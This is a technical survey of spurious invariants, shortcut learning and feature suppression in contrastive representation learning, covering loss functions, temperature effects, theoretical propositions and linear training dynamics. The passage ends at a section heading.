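# Spurious Invariants and Shortcut Learning in Contrastive Representation Learning

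## Contrastive objectives, invariants and shortcuts

Contrastive representation learning trains a neural network, called an encoder, to turn inputs such as photographs, sentences or recordings into vectors that lie close together when the inputs match and far apart when they don't. The vector for an input is called its embedding, or representation. Engineers usually want embeddings they can reuse for other tasks, rather than the matching itself. Matching is a convenient training task because a computer can generate any number of matching examples without human labelling.

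In contrastive learning, a network can often solve the matching task with one easy property of the data, such as colour, and its embeddings may then contain little information about other properties. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes self-supervised methods, which train without labels and include contrastive learning, as especially prone to this problem.

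### Pairs and embeddings

Contrastive training compares an example, called the anchor, with positives, which the training procedure treats as matching it, and negatives, which it treats as not matching. Without labels, positives usually come from augmentation. The procedure alters one image twice at random, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and the two altered copies, or views, form a positive pair. Views of the other images in the batch (the set of images that the network processes in one training step) serve as negatives. A batch of N images gives 2N views, each with one positive and 2N − 2 negatives. With 6,144 images, a batch size that Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) used in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, each anchor has 12,286 negatives. The procedure doesn't check whether a negative shows the same kind of object as the anchor, so if the batch holds two photographs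 of golden retrievers, the loss pushes their representations apart.

Khosla and colleagues use class labels to choose positives. Every image in the batch that shares the anchor's label counts as a positive, so images of two different dogs form a positive pair if both are labeled "dog".

Some applications use distances between embeddings directly. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a face encoder so that distances could be used for verification (deciding whether two photographs show the same person), recognition and clustering. More commonly, the encoder is first trained on unlabelled data, then either fine-tuned on a labelled task or given a small prediction head trained on top. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes this pipeline as standard. The person who fine-tunes the encoder or trains the head may not be the one who chose the pairs, and may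 need a property that nobody had in mind when choosing them.

A small projection network usually sits between the encoder and the loss. In Khosla and colleagues' set-up, the encoder outputs 2,048 numbers, and the projection network reduces them to the 128 on which the loss acts. After training, they discard the projection network and use the encoder's 2,048 outputs. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2021) describes the vector before the projection as a much better feature representation than the one after it. The loss therefore doesn't act directly on the vectors people use, which complicates any test of what an encoder has learned.

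### Three loss functions

Write f(x) for the embedding of x, d(x, y) for the distance between two embeddings, and [z]₊ for z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The pair loss goes back to Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, who wanted a function that maps similar inputs to nearby points and also works on inputs it has never met. In the notation of Zeng (2025), in *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss*, with P the positive pairs and N the negative pairs, it is

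$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{(x,y)\in P} d(x,y)^2 + \sum_{(x,y)\in N} [\,m - d(x,y)\,]_+^2$$

Every positive pair adds its squared distance. A negative pair adds something only while it is closer than the margin m.

The triplet loss compares two distances from the same anchor a, one to a positive p and one to a negative n:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \sum_{(a,p,n)} [\,d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2 + m\,]_+$$

The triplet loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin, in squared distance. Schroff and colleagues preferred it for faces because the pair loss pulls all photographs of one person towards a single point, whereas the triplet loss leaves them some spread. They did not test this against the pair loss. Zeng compared the two losses on small networks and found about 2.4 times as much variance within classes under the triplet loss on synthetic clusters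 (0.074 against 0.031) and about twice as much on handwritten digits. The margin was 1 throughout, but it applies to a distance in the pair loss and to a difference of squared distances in the triplet loss, so the two settings are not quite equivalent.

Most of the work on shortcuts concerns a third loss, InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They set it up as a classification problem: one sample in a set is the positive, and the model has to pick it out. In the form now usual, with s for cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles), the loss for one anchor with K negatives is

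$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

where s_p is the similarity of the anchor to its positive, s_i its similarity to the i-th negative, and τ the temperature.

With a single negative n, InfoNCE comes close to a triplet loss. Dividing through by the numerator gives

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{(s_n - s_p)/\tau}\right)$$

For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so s_n − s_p is half of d(a,p)² − d(a,n)². The function log(1 + eʸ) always lies between [y]₊ and [y]₊ + log 2. Multiplying by 2τ therefore gives

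$$[\,d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2\,]_+ \;\le\; 2\tau L \;\le\; [\,d(a,p)^2 - d(a,n)^2\,]_+ + 2\tau \log 2$$

Up to scale, InfoNCE with one negative is a smoothed triplet loss with margin 0. At τ = 0.1, the rescaled loss differs from the triplet loss by at most 0.14, where squared distances range from 0 to 4. The smoothing acts partly like a margin, since the InfoNCE loss is still log 2 when the positive and negative are equally far from the anchor, and it keeps falling as the positive becomes closer than the negative.

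Khosla and colleagues derive a triplet form by another route, with a margin of 2τ. That value deserves little weight because their first approximation assumes that the positive is much more similar to the anchor than the negative is, while their second assumes that the two are about equally similar. A single expansion around equal similarity gives a margin of 4τ log 2, or about 2.8τ. Neither version includes the triplet loss's cut-off at zero, which stops a triplet from contributing once the margin is met.

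When there are many negatives, the temperature determines how much each one counts. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that a negative with similarity s to the anchor receives a share of the repulsion proportional to e^(s/τ), so hard negatives, those the current encoder places close to the anchor, count for more. At τ = 0.07, a negative with similarity 0.9 receives about 300 times the repulsion of one with similarity 0.5; at τ = 0.2, it receives about 7 times as much. As τ goes to zero, the loss becomes a triplet loss with margin 0 on the nearest negative alone, and as τ grows without limit, all negatives count equally. When Wang and Liu trained with these two limiting losses, the model learned nothing useful with the first and did clearly worse with the second than with ordinary InfoNCE. They also point out that, without labels, an anchor's nearest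 negatives are often images with similar content, so a very low temperature pushes apart images that belong together.

### What the pairs determine about an attribute

These formulas contain only distances or similarities between embeddings, with no terms for attributes such as colour or shape. The choice of pairs therefore determines which attributes can lower the loss.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained encoders on the Trifeature dataset. Each image shows one shape in one colour with one texture, and each of these attributes has ten possible values. For any attribute, there are three cases.

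| Within positive pairs | Across negatives | Effect of using the attribute | Example with colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Varies | Lowers the loss | Both views are crops of one drawing, and the batch mixes colours |
| Constant | Constant | No help | Both views are crops of one drawing, and every drawing in the batch is red |
| Varies | Varies | Costs | Each view gets a new random colour |

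Suppose an encoder represents only colour, mapping ten colours to ten orthogonal unit vectors, and InfoNCE uses nine negatives at τ = 0.1. If every negative differs from the anchor in colour, the loss is log(1 + 9e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.0004, so encoding shape and texture as well could hardly reduce it. If all nine negatives share the anchor's colour, the loss is log 10, or about 2.3, the same as for an encoder that maps every image to the same vector.

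Real batches fall in between. A collision is a negative that shares the anchor's value for an attribute, so that attribute cannot separate the two. With k collisions on colour, this encoder's loss is about log(1 + k), and the encoder can reduce it further only by using another attribute.

When each view gets a new random colour, the positive is no more likely than any negative to match the anchor's colour. The average loss is then at least log 10, and it is higher if the encoder gives different colours different vectors. If one negative matches the anchor's colour and the positive does not, the loss for that draw is about 10.

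Robinson and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, every encoder that minimises the contrastive loss completely discards any attribute that is constant across all the examples being compared.

A feature can also be only partly constant under augmentation. A slight shift of hue leaves a red drawing reddish, so colour remains useful. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) derives when augmentation is strong enough to suppress a feature, for a single linear layer with weight matrix W trained on InfoNCE. W changes at the rate WX, where X is the weighted covariance of differences between images minus the weighted covariance of differences produced by augmentation. Along a direction where augmentation moves the data more than the images differ among themselves, X is negative and the weight shrinks towards zero.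 The proof holds X fixed during training, and Jing and colleagues expect the condition to depend on subtler properties of the augmentation when the network is not linear.

### Invariant, shortcut, suppression

From here on, an "invariant" is a property that stays the same within positive pairs and can therefore be used to recognise them. Much of the literature instead uses "invariance" for a property of the encoder: its output does not change when some aspect of the input does. With cropped drawings in a mixed batch, colour, shape and texture are all invariants, and any of them would largely solve the task.

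A spurious invariant is a property that is enough to match the training pairs but is not the one the representation is meant to capture. Colour is therefore spurious when the purpose is to recognise shapes, but not when it is to sort paint samples. Two random crops of one photograph tend to share their distribution of colours as well as the object they show, and Chen and colleagues note that the learned representations are significantly worse without augmentations that shift the colours. Shifting the colours makes them vary within positive pairs, so they no longer help to match the pairs. Often this remedy is not available, because nobody knows which property to randomise or because randomising it would also damage the wanted one.

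A shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds in training by relying on an easy feature and fails when that feature stops being informative. One example is the rule that two images of the same colour show the same drawing, which fails in a batch where every drawing is red. Feature suppression occurs when the encoder fails to represent a useful feature because another feature already solves the training task. The two often occur together, but an encoder that relies mainly on colour could still represent shape, which would be a shortcut without suppression.

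Robinson and colleagues define suppression strictly. An encoder suppresses shape if the embeddings of circles, taken over all colours and textures, have exactly the same distribution as the embeddings of squares. It distinguishes shape if the two sets of embeddings do not overlap. Most trained encoders will fall between these two cases. The definition also leaves out the cause of suppression, so an encoder that maps everything to one point suppresses shape even though no other feature caused it to.

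Class collapse resembles feature suppression but occurs when training uses labels. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with dogs and cats, some fluffy and some not. If the label is the species, a fluffy dog and a smooth-haired dog can form a positive pair, so fluffiness varies within positive pairs and the subclasses may merge. The paper defines collapse as the case where no linear classifier on the embeddings of new examples can tell fluffy from smooth better than chance. Here, the positive pairs discourage the encoder from representing fluffiness. In feature suppression, the lost feature would have helped identify positive pairs, but the encoder misses it because an easier feature was enough.

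In dimensional collapse, the embeddings fill only some of the directions open to them, whatever they represent. (In complete collapse every input gets the same vector, which the negatives are there to prevent.) Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that makes its positives by augmentation, on the ImageNet photographs and computed the spread of its 128-dimensional embeddings in each direction after the projection network. The spread had dropped to zero in about 30 directions, according to Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022). *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports no such collapse before the projection network, although Jing and colleagues did find it in the encoder's own output when they trained without one. Dimensional collapse and suppression can each occur without the other. An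 encoder could spread fine distinctions of hue over all 128 directions and hold nothing about shape, or it could fit colour, shape and texture into a few directions and leave the others empty.

Wei and Yuan (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning*, use "spurious invariance" in nearly the opposite sense to the one adopted here. They apply it to medical scans in which the augmentation itself obscures a faint sign of disease. Because the encoder has to give both views the same embedding, it becomes insensitive to the sign. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) likewise reports that common augmentations cause undesired invariances. In these cases the encoder discards a wanted feature because it varies within positives, whereas a spurious invariant in the sense used here is an unwanted feature that the encoder keeps because it is constant within positives. Stronger augmentation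 of a feature therefore helps against a spurious invariant but makes the other fault worse.

### Linear readout

To find out whether an encoder represents shape, researchers usually freeze it, compute embeddings for a set of labelled drawings, and train a linear classifier to predict shape from the embeddings. The classifier's accuracy on new drawings is the linear readout of shape. It takes little compute and is easy to compare across encoders, and most experimental results on suppression are linear readouts.

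Reading a feature accurately from an encoder does not show that the encoder learned it during training. Robinson and colleagues note that colour is already highly readable from an encoder with random weights. Chen and colleagues found 18% accuracy on handwritten digits from an untrained network, compared with 10% for guessing. The untrained network is therefore the right baseline for a readout, rather than chance.

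A high readout also does not show that a feature affects how similar the encoder makes two images. Suppose one part of the embedding encodes colour with values around 1, and another encodes shape with values around 0.01. A linear classifier can multiply the shape values by a hundred and read shape perfectly. But two drawings that differ in colour are about ten thousand times as far apart, in squared distance, as two that differ only in shape, so a search for similar images would return drawings of the same colour, largely regardless of shape. A feature can also be readable without affecting the loss, because researchers take the readout from the encoder's output, and the projection network can remove the feature before the loss is computed.

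A low readout does not prove suppression either, because it rules out only a linear trace of the feature, and Robinson and colleagues' strict definition requires no trace of any kind.

Another measure, worst-group accuracy, applies specifically to spurious features and is computed from a trained classifier's errors. Suppose that in a set of photographs most dogs stand on grass and most cats in a forest. Class and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. A classifier that relies on the background can have a good average accuracy and still misclassify nearly every cat on grass.

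## What the loss function allows

A single invariant can bring a contrastive loss close to its minimum. How much a second invariant would lower the loss depends on the form of the loss, the number of negatives and the temperature. This amount can be calculated for simple data.

### Three attributes under the triplet loss

Suppose drawings vary independently in colour, shape and texture, with ten equally likely values each. Augmentation changes none of the three, and every negative is a random drawing. An encoder that uses only colour maps all drawings of one colour to the same point and places different colours at a squared distance of at least the margin m. The positive therefore coincides with the anchor. Nine negatives in ten have another colour, so their triplets have zero loss. The tenth is a collision with the same colour as the anchor, so it also coincides with the anchor and its triplet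 has a loss of m. The mean loss is 0.1m.

If the encoder also represents shape, only negatives that match the anchor in both colour and shape contribute to the loss. These are one in a hundred, so the mean loss is 0.01m. Adding texture lowers it to 0.001m. An encoder that maps every drawing to the same point has a loss of m, so colour reduces the loss by 0.9m. Shape reduces it by another 0.09m and texture by another 0.009m, so each added invariant reduces the loss by a tenth as much as the previous one.

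How much an attribute lowers the loss therefore depends on what the encoder already captures. Suppose half the drawings are filled in and half are outlines. Capturing this difference lowers the loss by 0.5m if the encoder captures nothing else, but by only 0.05m if it already captures colour. The second figure also relies on a favourable assumption, that fill and colour are independent. If each colour always appeared with the same shape, such as red with circles and blue with squares, shape would add nothing to colour.

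The encoder also needs room to keep all the combinations apart. Suppose it represents each of the three attributes as one of ten orthogonal unit vectors, concatenates them, and rescales the result to length 1. Two drawings that differ in one attribute then have a squared distance of 2/3, compared with 2 for drawings of different colours when the encoder represents colour alone. With a margin of 1, each pair that differs in one attribute incurs a loss of 1/3. These pairs make up 2.7% of negatives, so the mean loss is 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01, exactly what colour and shape achieve without texture. A better arrangement of the thousand combinations would avoid this extra loss, but training would have to find it, and the mean loss would fall by at most 0.009.

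### Bits and batch size under InfoNCE

InfoNCE compares the positive with many negatives at once, so collisions are more common. Consider an idealised encoder that reads one feature with 2^b equally likely values, or b bits of information. At a low enough temperature, its loss with k collisions is log(1 + k), as for the colour-only encoder earlier. The figures below assume 1,023 negatives and are in nats (units of natural logarithm).

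| Bits read | Possible values | Expected collisions | Loss at that number of collisions | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,023 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The mean never exceeds the value in the fourth column, because the logarithm flattens as k grows. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten bits, the amount of information needed to pick one item out of 1,024. An encoder that already extracts 15 bits can lower the loss almost no further by learning another feature, even one that might be useful later. Five independent colour measurements with eight distinguishable levels each would supply 15 bits.

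The temperature has to be low enough because negatives that don't collide also add to the loss. If different values have similarity 0, these negatives add about 1,023e^(−1/τ) inside the logarithm, which is about 0.05 at τ = 0.1 and two millionths at τ = 0.05. The amount at τ = 0.1 is more than the collisions contribute in the 15-bit case. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) gives conditions under which InfoNCE on a finite set of pairs falls to zero as the temperature does.

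A larger batch restores the incentive, but at a steep price. With K negatives, the expected number of collisions is K/2^b, so the mean loss lies between two bounds:

$$\log 2\,\left(1 - e^{-K/2^b}\right) \;\le\; E[L] \;\le\; \log\left(1 + K/2^b\right)$$

The lower bound holds because any batch with at least one collision has a loss of at least log 2. Both bounds depend only on the ratio K/2^b. Keeping the loss at a given level requires doubling K for each additional bit the encoder reads. One expected collision requires about a million negatives at 20 bits and more than a billion at 30.

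Chen and colleagues reach the same figure for 30 bits and note that it exceeds the size of most datasets. To test the saturation directly, they trained a network on images containing only k random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads embeddings apart. This part stopped improving once k passed a few bits. In their RandBit experiment, adding a few such bits to ordinary images was enough to stop the encoder learning from the picture.

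*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case by training SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a different watermark added to the corner of each one. The loss drops quickly to zero once the encoder has learned the watermark. A unique watermark for each of the 50,000 training photographs carries about 15.6 bits, close to the last row of the table.

### Robinson and colleagues' two propositions

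In these examples a second feature always lowers the loss at least slightly. Robinson and colleagues prove that with sufficiently rich features it need not lower it at all. They assume that each image arises from several independent features, each uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the sphere of embeddings. The image determines the features, augmented copies of different images never coincide, and the encoder can be any measurable function, which in practice means any function at all. They let the number of negatives go to infinity, where the loss becomes, up to a constant,

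$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,E\,\|f(x) - f(x^+)\|^2 + E\,\log E\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}$$

with x⁺ the positive and x⁻ a negative. The alignment term, on the left, is zero when the two views of every image share an embedding. The uniformity term, on the right, is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, and by a theorem of Wang and Isola (2020) only then.

According to Proposition 1, for every feature there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof uses an encoder that outputs the value of one feature and ignores the rest. Both views of an image share that value, so alignment is perfect. The feature is uniform on the sphere, so the embeddings are too. This encoder is therefore optimal, and since the features are independent, its output contains no information about the others. The same construction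 works for every feature. Robinson and colleagues conclude that suppression is not simply a failure to optimise the loss well enough.

The construction requires every feature to take enough values to fill the sphere by itself. Colour in the Trifeature drawings has only ten values, so an encoder that uses only colour maps all the drawings to ten points. That encoder does not minimise the loss, so Proposition 1 does not apply to these drawings.

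The temperature affects how far such an encoder is from the minimum. The next table compares the triplet loss with InfoNCE for the three ten-value attributes. The InfoNCE columns assume 1,023 negatives and an orthogonal vector for each combination. They also use the average number of collisions, and this approximation overstates the 0.73 by about 0.1.

| What the encoder reads | Triplet loss | InfoNCE, τ = 0.1 | InfoNCE, τ = 1 |
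|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Colour | 0.1m | 4.64 | 6.09 |
| Colour and shape | 0.01m | 2.42 | 5.95 |
| Colour, shape and texture | 0.001m | 0.73 | 5.93 |

At τ = 0.1, shape lowers the loss by 2.2, almost as much as colour did. At τ = 1, colour lowers it by 0.84 and shape by only 0.14, because a negative of another colour now has more than a third of the weight of a collision, so removing collisions makes less difference. This fits Robinson and colleagues' finding that encoders trained at high temperature represent colour well and shape badly. If an encoder trained at τ = 0.1 on such drawings fails to represent shape, the value of the loss does not explain the failure, because representing shape would have made the loss much lower.

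Proposition 2 states that every encoder that minimises the loss discards a feature, such as colour, that is constant across all the examples being compared, even if it changes from batch to batch. It makes the same assumptions about the features as Proposition 1. The proof treats one colour at a time. Within the red images, the loss is the ordinary limiting loss, so the red embeddings must be spread evenly over the sphere. The same is true of the blue embeddings, so the two distributions are identical and no classifier can recover colour from an embedding.

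This proof also depends on how rich the features are. With ten shapes and ten textures, the red drawings occupy at most 100 points. The loss never compares a red drawing with a blue one, so an encoder could use one optimal arrangement for red and a rotated copy of it for blue. Rotating an even covering of the sphere leaves it unchanged, but rotating 100 points generally moves them, so their positions would reveal the colour. When the other attributes have few values, constant-colour batches therefore remove the incentive to encode colour but do not penalise an encoder that does so.

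In *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*, Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) report a result that at first seems to contradict Proposition 1. They study paired data of two kinds, such as images and captions, and learn the temperature during training. As the temperature goes to zero, the limiting loss goes to minus infinity for every continuous encoder that aligns the pairs perfectly, so it cannot be used to rank these encoders. The paper therefore rounds the embeddings to finitely many values and compares encoders at each level of rounding. Under this comparison, every minimiser has as many dimensions as the two kinds of data share. In the paper's synthetic example, the paired inputs shared two coordinates and the encoders had three output dimensions. The trained embeddings used two dimensions rather than one.

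The two results are compatible. In Robinson and colleagues' setting, one feature already has as many dimensions as the sphere, so an encoder that captures only that feature can still use every dimension. When the output has spare dimensions, Gui and colleagues' theorem is a reason to expect an encoder that minimises the loss to capture more than one feature. But the theorem concerns the number of dimensions rather than the number of features, and a colour with ten separate values has no dimensions in this sense.

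### Are suppressing encoders stuck?

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) attribute feature suppression to the training process. They argue that an encoder with enough output dimensions could reach a lower loss without suppressing features, but training gets stuck before it does. If they are right, it would help to push the encoder past the points where it gets stuck, which they do by adding a loss that requires the network to predict parts of the input. According to Robinson and colleagues, however, an encoder can reach the global minimum and still suppress features.

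Li and colleagues start their proof with the best arrangement of embeddings in a small number of dimensions. Their "lifting operator" places the same arrangement in a larger space by adding zeros to each vector. This leaves all similarities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The gradient has no component in the new dimensions, so if it was zero before lifting, it remains zero. Li and colleagues then argue that an encoder with fewer than about 100 dimensions must lose information about images, and that training can stall at its lifted copy, which contains no more information.

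They add that the lifted copy's loss is barely above the global minimum. At τ = 0.1, the formula they use gives a lowest possible limiting loss of about 0.98 in 50 dimensions, 0.50 in 100 and 0.25 in 200, so doubling the dimensions from 100 to 200 lowers it by only about 0.25. By comparison, an encoder that maps everything to one point has a limiting loss of 10.

This argument has two gaps. First, the claim that few dimensions force an encoder to lose information is unproven, and it is false for arbitrary encoders, since a thousand drawings can each have their own point on a circle. Second, Li and colleagues' introduction describes many local minima, but the proof shows only that a lifted arrangement is a local minimum or a saddle point. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still decreases in some direction.

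A small example shows how a suppressed feature can supply that direction. Suppose an encoder with a three-dimensional output arranges drawings evenly round a circle by hue, leaving the third dimension unused. Each drawing shows a circle or a square, equally common at every hue, and the encoder ignores which. Then move every circle up by a small amount ε and every square down by ε, keeping all vectors at length 1. Two views of one drawing show the same shape and move together, so the positives remain aligned. Two random drawings with similarity s have an average similarity of (1 − ε²)s after the move. On average, similar drawings have moved apart and dissimilar ones slightly closer together. InfoNCE weights similar negatives more heavily, so the loss falls. The arrangement that suppresses shape is therefore a saddle point, and encoding shape lowers the loss from there. Training could still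 spend a long time nearby, where the gradient is small.

Calder and Lee (2025), in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, make a stronger claim than Li and colleagues. They state that any encoder that is unaffected by augmentation and gathers all the data at a finite number of symmetrically placed points is a strict local minimum, apart from rotations of the whole arrangement, whatever the data look like. However, their proof only considers moving all the images at a point together, not splitting them up, as an encoder would if it began to separate red circles from red squares. In their formula for small changes, moving apart two images that share a point lowers the loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a colour-only encoder is trapped at a local minimum.

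*Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for a related problem. When the data have class labels and the embeddings can move freely instead of being produced by a network, every local minimum is global as long as there are more dimensions than classes. Training without labels resembles treating each image as its own class, so the condition is far from met, with perhaps 128 dimensions for a million images. It therefore remains open whether true local minima trap real encoders. Based on the calculations above, slow training near a saddle point is a more plausible obstacle for drawings with a few attributes.

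### Which functions the encoder can compute

Robinson and colleagues' constructions allow the encoder to be any function. Real networks are more limited, and such limits can change which encoders minimise the loss. *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (2022) shows that, in a simple model with a linear encoder, minimising the contrastive loss recovers all the underlying features, up to their order.

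In *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023) study encoders that output d binary values, so each image maps to one of the 2^d vertices of a hypercube. They group the images into clusters and make two assumptions. The first is that if a function available for one of the outputs splits a cluster, it also separates some image in that cluster from one of the image's own augmented copies, so splitting a cluster worsens alignment. The second is that some available encoder keeps every cluster together and spreads the images evenly over the vertices.

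Under these assumptions, with d above 3 and a low enough temperature, the minimisers of InfoNCE are exactly the encoders that keep clusters together and cover the vertices evenly. This holds for any number of negatives, even one, whereas the result of Robinson and colleagues requires infinitely many. If there are exactly 2^d clusters, each gets its own vertex, and a small network trained on the embeddings can solve every task that depends only on the cluster.

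The guarantee does not hold without the restriction on the encoder. Parulekar and colleagues prove that on some datasets an unrestricted encoder can minimise the loss and still have an error of at least 50% on a yes-or-no question about the clusters, whatever classifier is trained on top. For example, the encoder could send half the dogs and half the cats to each vertex, and the loss would not penalise this as long as every photograph stayed with its own altered copies.

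They also consider the case where no available encoder can both keep the clusters together and cover the vertices evenly. They show that an encoder that splits clusters and covers the vertices almost evenly cannot be a minimiser, but the proof needs a stronger assumption about how often splitting a cluster separates an image from its copies. It also needs a number of negatives that grows exponentially with d, and it doesn't rule out a very uneven minimiser that splits clusters.

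Even the favourable theorem allows suppression when there are more clusters than vertices. Suppose images have ten independent yes-or-no attributes, which form 1,024 clusters, and the encoder has five outputs. An encoder that encodes any five of the attributes keeps the clusters together and covers the 32 vertices evenly, so it minimises the loss while discarding the other five. This is the same result as Proposition 1, but with binary features. Since every choice of five attributes gives the same loss, training has to select one, for instance by favouring the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest weights.

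The clusters also need not match the categories that people care about. Parulekar and colleagues put two images in the same cluster when no available function unaffected by augmentation can tell them apart. If the network can recognise grass, and cropping leaves the grass visible, then dogs on grass and dogs in a forest form separate clusters. An encoder that sorts photographs by background then preserves clusters as well as one that sorts them by species. When there are too few vertices for both distinctions, the two encoders can have the same loss.

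## What gradient descent learns first

When several encoders reach the same low loss, the training procedure determines which one results. Networks train by gradient descent, which starts from small random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When the encoder is a linear function of its input, researchers can often work out this process by hand. In the linear models below, gradient descent first learns the features that differ most between images and that augmentation does not change.

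### One direction at a time

*On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins et al., 2023) solves the training dynamics of a linear encoder f(x) = Wx under a simplified Barlow Twins loss. This loss has no explicit negatives and is lowest when each output agrees across the two views of an image and different outputs are uncorrelated.

Their solution treats each direction in the input separately. For data with mean zero, let γ be the covariance between the two views of an image along a direction. It is large when images differ a lot along the direction and augmentation changes it little. If s is the weight that the encoder gives the direction, then

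$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 4\gamma s\,(1 - \gamma s^2)$$

A small weight grows exponentially at rate 4γ and levels off at 1/√γ. Starting from s₀, it reaches that level at about

$$t \approx \frac{\log\left(1/(\gamma s_0^2)\right)}{8\gamma}$$

Suppose γ is 1 for colour and 0.1 for shape, and both weights start at 0.001. The encoder learns colour at time 1.7 and shape at time 20. If training stops at time 10, the encoder represents colour but almost nothing about shape.

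If the encoder has only one output, it learns colour and never learns shape. When training starts from small weights, an encoder with d outputs learns the d directions with the largest γ. These directions also need the smallest weights, since the final squared weight is 1/γ, which is 1 for colour and 10 for shape. Simon and colleagues prove that, among all encoders with zero loss, those using the top d directions have the smallest total squared weight. In this model, the features the encoder learns fastest are also the ones that a preference for small weights would select.

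They checked the solution by training a linear encoder with ten outputs on two random crops of each of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. The loss fell in separate steps at the predicted times. They then trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and a third method, VICReg. With small starting weights, the embeddings again gained one dimension at a time, and so did the layers before the projection network. With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less distinct, and some dimensions appeared a few at a time.

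### An embedding too small for every feature

The linear model of Xue and colleagues has explicit features that compete for places in the embedding. Each image is a sum of orthogonal features plus noise:

$$x = (y\phi_1 + \mu_1)v_1 + (y_{\text{sub}}\phi_2 + \mu_2)v_2 + (\rho_k\phi_k + \mu_k)v_k + \xi$$

In the example of dogs and cats, y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and y_sub is +1 for a fluffy animal and −1 for a smooth one. The third term is a feature irrelevant to both, such as a grass or forest background, drawn at random for each image from K − 2 possibilities. The φ's are the feature strengths, and the μ's are their averages, which are zero unless stated otherwise. Augmentation replaces only the noise ξ.

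The encoder is linear with p outputs and a bias (a constant added to each output). Xue and colleagues train it on the spectral contrastive loss, where x⁺ is another view of the same image and x⁻ a view of a random one:

$$L = -2\,E[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)] + E\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right]$$

Without noise, a feature with variance v and weight s contributes −2vs² + v²s⁴ to this loss, which equals (1 − vs²)² − 1. The contribution reaches its minimum of −1 at s² = 1/v, whatever the feature's variance. A model with p outputs can therefore reach the same minimal loss with any p features. Features with lower variance need larger weights to do so. For example, a feature with variance 0.5 needs a squared weight of 2, while one with variance 0.8 needs 1.25.

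Theorem 5.1 makes this precise for the noisy model. It uses a list containing the variances of all K features (φ₁² for the class, φ₂² for fluffiness, φₖ²/(K − 2) for each irrelevant feature) and an entry of 1 for the bias, which can also take up an output. If p is at most K and the class variance is not among the p largest entries, then with high probability some encoder that minimises the loss represents the class, but the minimising encoder with the smallest weights gives the class a weight of exactly zero. The theorem requires far more input dimensions than the square of the number of training views.

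Suppose the encoder has three outputs, and the variances are 0.9 and 0.6 for two backgrounds, 0.8 for fluffiness and 0.5 for the class. The smallest-weight encoder keeps the bias, the first background and fluffiness, so it has no information about whether the animal is a dog. It would still omit the class at a class variance of 0.79, but at 0.81 the class would completely replace fluffiness. An irrelevant feature has to be strong to have a higher variance than the class, because it appears in only some of the images. With ten possible backgrounds, a background feature must be about 3.2 times as strong as the class feature to have the same variance.

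Gradient descent behaved the same way in simulations of the linear model. Xue and colleagues raised the strength of one irrelevant feature and trained the model to convergence ten times at each setting. The weight on the class feature dropped once the irrelevant feature's variance exceeded the class variance. When the two variances were equal, some runs learned the class feature and others learned the irrelevant one.

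The theorem suggests enlarging the embedding until every feature fits. Xue and colleagues tried this on MNIST RandBit, a dataset of handwritten digits with an extra channel of random bits that both views share. Adding bits worsened the suppression of the digits. Enlarging the embedding reduced it, but with 15 bits, suppression persisted even in large embeddings.

They also added one or two random bits to CIFAR photographs and trained ResNet-18, a smaller image network, at three widths. With one bit added to CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 100 fine categories rose from 12% at width 4 to 34% at width 64 and 39% at width 128. But this changes the width of the network as well as the size of the embedding, and a wider network would probably classify photographs without added bits better too, so not all of the gain can be attributed to reduced suppression.

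### When augmentation disturbs the wanted feature

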